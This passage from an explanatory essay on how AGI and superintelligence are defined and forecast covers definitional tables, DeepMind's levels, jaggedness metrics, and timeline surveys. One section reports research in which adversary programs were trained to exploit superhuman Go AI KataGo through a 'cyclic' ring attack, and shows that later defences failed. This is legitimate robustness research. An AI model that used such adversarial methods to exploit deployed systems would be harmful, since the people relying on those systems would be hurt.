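| Bostrom (1998) | The best human brains, in practically every field | Yes, if a clear lead makes it "much smarter" |
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans, on essentially all cognitive tasks | Yes, if "all humans" means each one separately |
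| Altman | OpenAI's research team, and Altman as chief executive | Probably not, since twenty copies face hundreds of researchers |
| Keep the Future Human | Collective human expertise | No, but it is a "full" AGI |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | No |

If computing became cheap enough to run a million copies, the same system might pass every test in the table without any change to the trained model. By the more demanding tests, then, whether a system is superintelligent depends on the hardware and on how well the copies work together. The proposed ban would cover the twenty-copy system only if "all humans" means each person individually.

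Since September 2026, the United States government has used "super intelligence" without comparison to humans. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in communications and other non-statutory documents. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

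The order gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in existing law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that meaning as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which seems to include spam filters. For now, an American official who announces a policy on "super intelligence" may therefore just mean AI. The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new federal definition, but only Congress can change the statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

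### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Even within one game, "superhuman" can be ambiguous. KataGo plays the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and each other's stones. It combines a neural network, which learned by playing against itself, with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits* per move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

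Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary began with a random network and played many games against frozen copies of KataGo, first early and weak versions, then stronger ones that searched more. It could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's parameters. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

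The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack that doesn't depend on passing. The adversary builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring. But its estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

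This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program when the program played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs. People can also use the adversary's trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

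### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with the cyclic attack under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. The resulting networks learned to beat the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against one of these networks at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

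In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own approach, with more training on more hand-written positions. The second was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved program. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches, with a transformer, the type used in language models. They wanted to know whether the local patches explained the blindness to large rings.

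Each defence failed against adversaries trained to beat it, even when the program used 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-written positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The transformer result isn't directly comparable with the others, because that program was weaker, at roughly the level of top humans. But it shows that the older type of network isn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots.

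The defences did make attacks harder. An adversary newly trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, one attack on KataGo's December 2023 network was of a new kind. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones and used the rule against repeating positions to revive a dead group. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues estimate this network becomes superhuman.

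### Average or worst-case performance

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a response posted on LessWrong, is correct if "superhuman" means having no weakness that a human could exploit. If it means beating humans who are just trying to play good Go, KataGo is superhuman by a wide margin. Tseng and colleagues call these worst-case and average-case performance, and their results show that a very large average-case advantage doesn't guarantee strong worst-case performance.

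A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could fix, or so many errors that someone could always find another exploit. The later experiments point towards the second possibility, at least for attackers who are able to train a new adversary. The number of separate flaws is less clear, since most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring.

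No human champion has faced an adversary trained on millions of games against a frozen copy of them, so the worst-case standard may seem unfair. People might have strange blind spots too. But a champion who lost to the ring trick would be on guard in the next game, and Tseng and colleagues note that the defence is easy to explain to a novice. KataGo saw many examples in training and still failed when the ring was a different size or had a different group inside. Its weakness is partly a lack of adaptability, because the network doesn't learn from its defeats unless someone retrains it.

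Genewein and colleagues' phrase "reliably outperforms" suggests more than a good average. KataGo might not meet their criterion even in Go, because tens of thousands of experts with ten years to study the program might find the ring trick. But Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited this weakness before their adversary found it. Average performance matters most to someone who wants help analysing a game. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud should care more about the worst case, because fraudsters will look for similar weaknesses.

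### What a superintelligence still couldn't do

Perfect play in Go is probably out of reach for any system. The game has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A computer that went through every position and erased a single bit for each would need around $10^{151}$ joules, while all the ordinary matter in the observable universe is equivalent to about $10^{70}$ joules. A cleverer method might skip nearly all of the positions, but nobody knows one that would make perfect play feasible.

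Genewein and colleagues include Landauer's principle among the limits they expect to bind any superintelligence. Physics also limits how fast matter can compute, how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy, and how fast signals travel. Even at the speed of light, a message takes at least 0.13 seconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side of the planet and back. For Bostrom's simulated brain, running at ten thousand times human speed, that delay is equivalent to about 22 minutes.

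Experiments take time as well. If a drug is supposed to prevent heart attacks over ten years, a superintelligence can't finish the trial in one year unless it can simulate the human body precisely enough that the trial doesn't need patients. Factories take time and materials to build, however good the plans are. The requirement to be ten times faster than human experts therefore can't apply to every task.

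Other limits concern knowledge. Measurements have finite precision, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every few days, measuring twice as precisely extends the useful forecast by only a few days.

Logic sets a stricter limit: no computer program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a superintelligent program could. Someone could then write a second program that obtains the prediction about its own behavior and does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and running forever if it is "stops". Either prediction would be wrong.

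We can infer little from these limits about which particular feats are possible. A program can still determine whether many ordinary programs will stop, and KataGo plays extremely strong Go without having solved the game. Genewein and colleagues accept that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

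## Breadth and level as two separate scales

"Levels of AGI" (also titled *Position*), a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, contains the best-known attempt to combine breadth and level. Its table has six levels of performance on one axis and two degrees of breadth, narrow and general, on the other. A narrow system handles one clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2024, and its fourth level, originally called "Virtuoso", is now called "Exceptional".

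| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | (not rated) | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
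| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | Superintelligence (none in 2023) |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system has to match the median among people who are literate and fluent in English.

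Stockfish, a chess engine that no human player can match, is at the top of the narrow column. So is DeepMind's AlphaFold, because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. Deep Blue is a level lower, although it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Morris and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because Kasparov won one game of that match and drew three, so Deep Blue was not clearly better than every human player.

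Early chatbots such as ChatGPT are general, but only at Level 1 (Emerging). In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged them Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, but Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, who equate "AGI" with the Competent level, still described the first AGI as a future system.

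A median human is harder to place because her level depends on the task list. She is clearly general, and she is Competent at reading a newspaper or planning a holiday, since she does these about as well as the typical person who does them. But she has probably never drafted a contract or read an X-ray, and at those tasks she is the unskilled human used to define Level 1, "Emerging". If the list is mostly specialist work, she is only Emerging, while a Competent AGI could do the work of a middling lawyer, programmer and radiologist, which almost nobody can. Genewein and colleagues treat "median human-level" and "Competent AGI" as the same thing, but the two match only on tasks that most adults can do.

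The calculator's Level 0 rating is odd too. A calculator multiplies better than anyone alive, and Musser calls it superhuman but narrow, so on performance alone it belongs at Level 5 with Stockfish. But Level 0 is for things that aren't AI at all, rather than for the lowest performance, which is why it also includes Mechanical Turk, a service through which people do small online tasks for pay. This fits poorly with the first principle that Morris and colleagues propose, which is to define AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it.

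The table is also limited by having only two columns for breadth. AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is in the same column as Stockfish, which plays only chess. The five degrees of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* are better for comparisons like this one.

### Measuring an uneven profile

A single rating doesn't show how much a system's ability varies from task to task. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes generality as a floor, a baseline of ability that can have spikes above it and valleys below. People are also better at some tasks than others, so the paper calls a model "jagged" only if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the typical human one. A model that was equally far above the human average at every task would not be jagged.

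To measure this, they first calculate how far the model is from the human average on each task:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the model's score, $\mu$ is the human average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely human scores are spread. $z$ is capped at, for example, 3 in either direction so that one very large advantage doesn't dominate the result. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the model's $z$-scores across all the tasks.

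Their worked example compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for school students, and ARC-AGI-1, an early set of Chollet's visual puzzles. People averaged 6.24 in the contest, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, a $z$-score of 1.99. On the puzzles it scored 41%, while people averaged 64%.

| Model | Maths contest | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
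|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model was better at both, but it improved much more on the puzzles, so its profile is both higher and smoother.

Two tests are too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to illustrate the method. How uneven a model looks also depends on the comparison group. The example compares the model with experts on mathematics but with ordinary people on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's contest score would probably reach the cap of 3 if it were compared with the general public, and its jaggedness index would rise to about 2.0.

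*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of abilities, estimating eight for each of several AI systems. The systems have much the same relative strengths and weaknesses but differ in overall level. Factual memory, language and social cognition are among their strongest abilities, while planning actions and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight) are among their weakest.

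### Five tasks and four rules

Suppose five tasks stand in for the full range of cognitive work. A system outperforms all skilled adults at proving theorems. Ranked against them on the other tasks, it is at the 99th percentile in translation, the 95th in summarising reports, the 60th in planning projects and the 20th in noticing when a customer is lying. Its mean percentile across the five tasks is 74.8, its median is 95 and its minimum is 20.

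Four of the five scores are 50 or higher, so the system meets a rule of "at least the 50th percentile on most tasks" and counts as a Competent AGI. It would fail if the rule required that percentile on all tasks, because its score on lying customers is below 50.

The word "most" also leaves room for several ratings. If the 20th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person, the system's level depends on the share of tasks it has to pass:

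| Share of tasks required | Highest level the system reaches |
|---|---|
| 60% | Expert |
| 80% | Competent |
| 90% | Emerging |

Morris and colleagues expect the right share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, and they decline to give a number. They point out that individual people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. But they also say that finding tasks people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system isn't an AGI at a given level, which is much closer to an "all tasks" rule.

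An aggregation rule determines whether strength at one task can make up for weakness at another. Raising the system's lowest score from 20 to 50 would increase the mean to 80.8, and so would raising its project planning score from 60 to 90. Only the first change would satisfy the "all tasks" rule, and neither would affect the median. Some rules also depend on how we divide the work into tasks. If we split the weakest task into three that each score 20, the system hasn't changed, but the mean falls to about 59 and the median to 60, while the minimum stays at 20.

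The best rule depends on what the rating is for. A company that needs only theorems and translations can ignore the 20, but the system couldn't take over a job that involves all five tasks. Even that company has to know where the system is weak. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability is uneven and hard to predict. The evidence it cites includes a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

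*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes scoring each family of abilities, such as memory or tool use, by the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family, and requiring every family's score to pass a threshold. This strict rule prevents strong results from masking a weakness, but a single badly designed test could deny a capable system its rating.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also set a stricter standard than the 2023 table, although the two papers share three authors. They propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, across ten faculties such as attention, reasoning and social cognition. They think a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This standard is less demanding than an "all tasks" rule, because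 each faculty covers many tasks and a system can be bad at some of them.

But most people would fail a requirement to reach the median in all ten faculties, so a system that just passed would be more well-rounded than the typical person. Half of the sample is below the median in any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Because human abilities are correlated, the real share would be larger, though still less than half.

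### Are breadth and level independent?

Musser, in explaining why Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI has already arrived, calls the level of intelligence "a second dimension, independent of generality". The argument is easiest to see with one system for each combination:

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Low level** | SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved simulated blocks in response to typed commands | An early chatbot |
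| **High level** | Stockfish | A superintelligence |

The three real systems show that neither breadth nor a high level of skill guarantees the other. They don't show that a system can be high in both, since the superintelligence is hypothetical and greater breadth might always mean somewhat less skill. Current models give some reason to doubt that tradeoff. Genewein and colleagues consider them superhuman in many respects, although not yet general enough to be AGI. The AI achievements they list include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

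The usual definition of breadth creates a different problem for the claim of independence. For Morris and colleagues, generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. *OS-MAP* (2025), an evaluation of AI agents that operate computers, treats depth and breadth as "orthogonal" dimensions but defines generality in the same way. If breadth means the number of tasks done at a given level, a system has a different breadth for each level. For the five-task system:

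| Level required | Tasks the system can do |
|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 5 |
| 50th percentile | 4 |
| 90th percentile | 3 |
| 99th percentile | 2 |
| Better than all humans | 1 |

Breadth and level are independent in the sense that one system can be broader while another is better at what it does. But a statement about a system's breadth is incomplete without a level, because requiring better performance can reduce the number of tasks the system counts as able to do and can never increase it.

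This also explains much of the disagreement about early chatbots. Agüera y Arcas calls them general because his standard is low. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but say that a system must also perform adequately, and that a model which can do mathematics but isn't reliably correct doesn't perform well enough. They call his version of AGI "Emerging AGI".

Superintelligence is defined by breadth as well as level. A system that greatly exceeds all humans in virtually all domains must also reach the human median in most of them, so every superintelligence is an AGI, as Erler and Müller say. The reverse isn't true, since a system exactly at the median in every task would be an AGI but still worse than half of skilled adults at each one.

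Superintelligence may not imply AGI if the two definitions use different rules for combining performance across tasks. If superintelligence covers "virtually all" tasks, with some exceptions allowed, and AGI covers "all tasks", a system with one serious weakness could be a superintelligence but not an AGI, which would be a strange result. The simplest solution is to allow at least as many exceptions for AGI as for superintelligence.

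### How long could AI stay at the human level?

A system at the median in every task may never exist. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because today's models already are. If the developers of the five-task system only raised its worst score from 20 to 50, it would pass the "all tasks" rule while already being better than everyone at proving theorems. The stricter the rule for AGI, the further ahead a system's strongest abilities are likely to be when it passes.

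Software also has advantages over brains that grow with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues list these:

- It can take in and produce information much faster. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- More hardware can speed up its internal processing, or let it follow many lines of thought at once.
- Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can memorise large parts of the internet.
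- It can move to a better computer, possibly while running.
- Developers can copy it along with everything it has learned, and can pause or restore the copies.
- Copies can share experience directly. Identical copies can even share the adjustments that training makes to their parameters.

A second copy of a trained model is available as soon as there is a computer to run it, whereas a second accountant takes as long to train as the first. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a laboratory running twenty copies of a human-level system could run about 20,000 for the same money five years later, without any improvement in the model. The trend might not last, and more advanced systems might need much more computing power.

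Digital systems also have disadvantages. Analog computation could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world partly because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know, whereas a machine with a fast connection may never need to. Language models can learn human abstractions from human writing, but it isn't clear whether that fully solves the problem. The list of advantages also describes what computers make possible, and current AI can't do all of it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

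Speed and copying don't turn mediocre work into excellent work, either. Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra works faster than he does but doesn't do anything he couldn't do on his own. Copies also share their weaknesses, so if one copy of KataGo loses to the ring trick, a thousand copies voting on each move probably will too.

Breadth can partly substitute for level, however. A system as good as a human expert in every field, but no better, would have a combination of skills that no person has. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI as they define them.

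AI therefore seems unlikely to stay at the human level in every respect for long. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near it is unlikely, at least for groups of AIs working together. But an AGI that isn't yet a superintelligence could exist for years. By Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of experts on virtually all tasks, and progress could be much slower on the hardest tasks than on the rest.

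### Whether a narrow system can be a superintelligence

Bostrom also used "superintelligence" more loosely. Erler and Müller report that he allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one area and can't be applied outside it. Erler and Müller give Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples.

One argument for this usage is that a system doesn't have to be general to have large effects. Erler and Müller think that domain-specific systems alone could make many human occupations less relevant. A program that could break into any computer would be dangerous even if it could do nothing else.

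The argument against the term "narrow superintelligence" is that people tend to drop the word "narrow". If narrow systems count, superintelligence has existed for as long as calculators have, and a ban on superintelligence would apply to chess engines. Much of the worry about superintelligence also depends on its breadth. People can always switch Stockfish off, because it has no information about switches, electricity or people. The 2023 table puts "Superhuman Narrow AI" and superintelligence in separate cells. "Narrow superhuman system" is a clearer name for programs like Stockfish.

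Some domains are hard to separate from others, though. Erler and Müller discuss a proposal for an AI moral adviser that would be better informed and better at processing information than any human moral expert, and they think it need not be an AGI. But to advise a family on whether to continue a dying relative's treatment, the adviser would have to understand medicine, law, grief and the particular people involved, none of which chess requires. Agüera y Arcas makes a similar claim about language, which he calls an "AGI-complete" task because mastering it makes a much broader range of abilities possible. If he is right, a system that was superhuman at language in general could not be narrow.

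## How the choice of definition moves forecasts

In mid-2026, forecasts made or updated that year included arrival dates for AGI of August 2028, October 2032 and 2050. The forecasters disagreed about how fast AI will improve, but they also defined AGI differently, so they were predicting the arrival of quite different machines.

### A video game, a maths exam and a model car

Metaculus (2023), a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single estimate, asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. To count, one system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

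- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart.
- Score at least 90% on a set of sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
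- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

Metaculus has a separate question about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on a prediction market, sets tests "completable by at least some humans", which is a higher bar. This system has to:

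- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and can send images and audio as well as text.
- Assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot body.
- Get at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

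Both questions require the system to be "unified". The wording quoted in Andy Matuschak's notes on AGI excludes a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems", so a collection of separate programs wouldn't count.

The weakly general system needs fairly little breadth or skill. Its breadth is measured by just four tests, and it needs to do only about as well on them as an ordinary educated adult. The general system needs more skill, and it also has to do manual work, which Morris and colleagues leave out of their definition of AGI. The exam rule sets a minimum score for each subject as well as a mean, so a very high score in physics can't make up for failing law.

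In late July 2026, Metaculus estimated that the weakly general system would arrive on 23 August 2028 and the general one in October 2032. The general system's robot requirement and tougher Turing test probably account for most of the four extra years, since language models are especially good at multiple-choice exams and short programming problems.

The estimated date for the weakly general system moved ten months later in about nine months, while AI models were improving quickly. In October 2025, the estimate on the question's page, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), was 17 October 2027. The estimate for the general system hardly moved. It was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

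The slip may have occurred because the tests are awkward to run. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, and a model that has read much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten SAT exams. Forecasters may partly be predicting whether anyone will bother to build and test a system that meets the exact conditions.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take after that. It counts an AI as superintelligent if it can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in the relevant field, either by itself or through systems it designs. This definition is broad enough to include sport and cooking. But it requires a lower level of ability than Bostrom's, since the AI only has to match the best people, not greatly exceed them.

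The estimated gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was 32.6 months in October 2025, according to *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021). For a superintelligent "oracle", which usually means a system that only answers questions, it was 22.4 months. In July 2025, when the estimated gap to superintelligence was 29.9 months, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from 8 months to 10 years, with a 12% chance of more than 50 years.

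The median gap of 32.6 months can't simply be added to the median date of August 2028, because when long delays are possible, the median of a total is usually later than the sum of the medians. Adding them puts a machine that matches the best humans at everything in the spring of 2031, more than a year before the date for the "first general AI system". That order is impossible, since such a machine could certainly put together a model car. Only about 330 people had forecast the gap, compared with roughly 1,800 for each of the dates, and they made their forecasts at different times.

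### Better than nine professionals out of ten

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition. The institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

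This standard corresponds to at least Expert level on the DeepMind scale, across almost all office work. A system that met it in every occupation except psychotherapy would fail. The standard compares systems with how well professionals performed in 2025, so it is tied to a fixed date, like Genewein and colleagues' threshold for ASI.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would judge AGI in this sense to exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

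News reports often shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which drops the condition. Taken together, the experts' answers imply a probability of only

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

that AGI arrives by 2050. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$, which happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This is a rough calculation, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

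The question's outcome also depends on a majority of panelists agreeing that AGI exists, which could happen well after the system is built. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the panel for asking what its members will say, but accepts that asking people about others' views can encourage honest answers.

The panel may also be underestimating progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI on software tasks, rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. When the institute asked about this measure, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

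A looser definition produces very different forecasts. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 5.9%, about six people, thought superintelligence exists. The sample is too small to show much about researchers in general, but "a wide range of tasks" is easier to satisfy than "every occupation".

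### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about "high-level machine intelligence" instead of "AGI". Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and should consider what is feasible rather than what companies have adopted.

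This definition is close to superintelligence. It requires machines to be better than workers, not just equal to them, at every task without exception. The margin can be small, though, so a machine could qualify without being "far more capable" than people.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The survey gives this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date was 2061 in the first survey. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

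AI Impacts also asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply, they can presumably do the job. So full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The researchers' answers put it decades later:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
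|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Part of it may be a *framing effect*, in which people answer much the same question differently depending on its wording. The two sets of questions in the 2023 survey differed in other ways too. People who received the version about occupations first had to estimate when several particular jobs would be automated, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also think a job involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong.

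AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers, though with only moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Combining them would greatly change the headline result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the well-documented problems with expert surveys, along with the risk of hearing mainly from researchers who are optimistic about their field.

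Explaining the differences between surveys by their definitions alone is risky. AI Impacts' "high-level machine intelligence" is harder to achieve than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI in almost every respect, yet its forecast date is eight years earlier. The surveys sampled different people at different times. The institute's definition also requires a commercial product and a panel majority that recognises it as AGI, while AI Impacts asks only whether machines could do the work.

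Still, the direction in which a survey's dates move is more informative than any single date, because the wording of the questions stays nearly the same between rounds. Both of AI Impacts' dates moved earlier in each of the last two rounds. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, but it considered none of the forecasts especially reliable.

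### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a series of milestones. The first is the automated coder. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says a system qualifies if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can fully automate AI research and development. A "top-expert-dominating" AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

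The automated coder must be highly capable but needs little breadth. It might be useless at law and still matter a great deal to the forecast, because the project expects automated coding to speed up AI research, which would produce the broader systems. How long each step takes depends largely on how strong that feedback is.

The project's estimates have varied a lot. In its original scenario, *AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That scenario was a fast one, and Kokotajlo's own median for the start of the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. By January 2026, the project expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, as Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports. Superintelligence came less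 than a year after the human level in the original scenario, and up to about four years after autonomous coding in the later forecast.

The August 2026 update made the estimates slightly shorter again. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted to delay it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to a further update in November 2026, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He says he disagrees with the project about this, so it presumably thinks an SAR that year is more likely than not.

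Zvi also writes that there is a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, by which he means an SAR or a TED-AI, neither of which is a superintelligence under the project's definition. Part of the seven-year difference between his 2027 and the project's earlier 2034 comes from using one word for different milestones.

| Forecast | Breadth | Level | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests | Typical educated adult | August 2028 |
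| Metaculus, first general AI system | Conversation, exams, programming, model building | Only some humans could pass | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every office occupation | 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better and cheaper than workers | 2042 |
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | Coding | Worth more to the leading company than its engineers | Early 2030s in January 2026, since shortened |
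| AI Futures Project, superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Much better than the best humans | 2034 in January 2026, since shortened |

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

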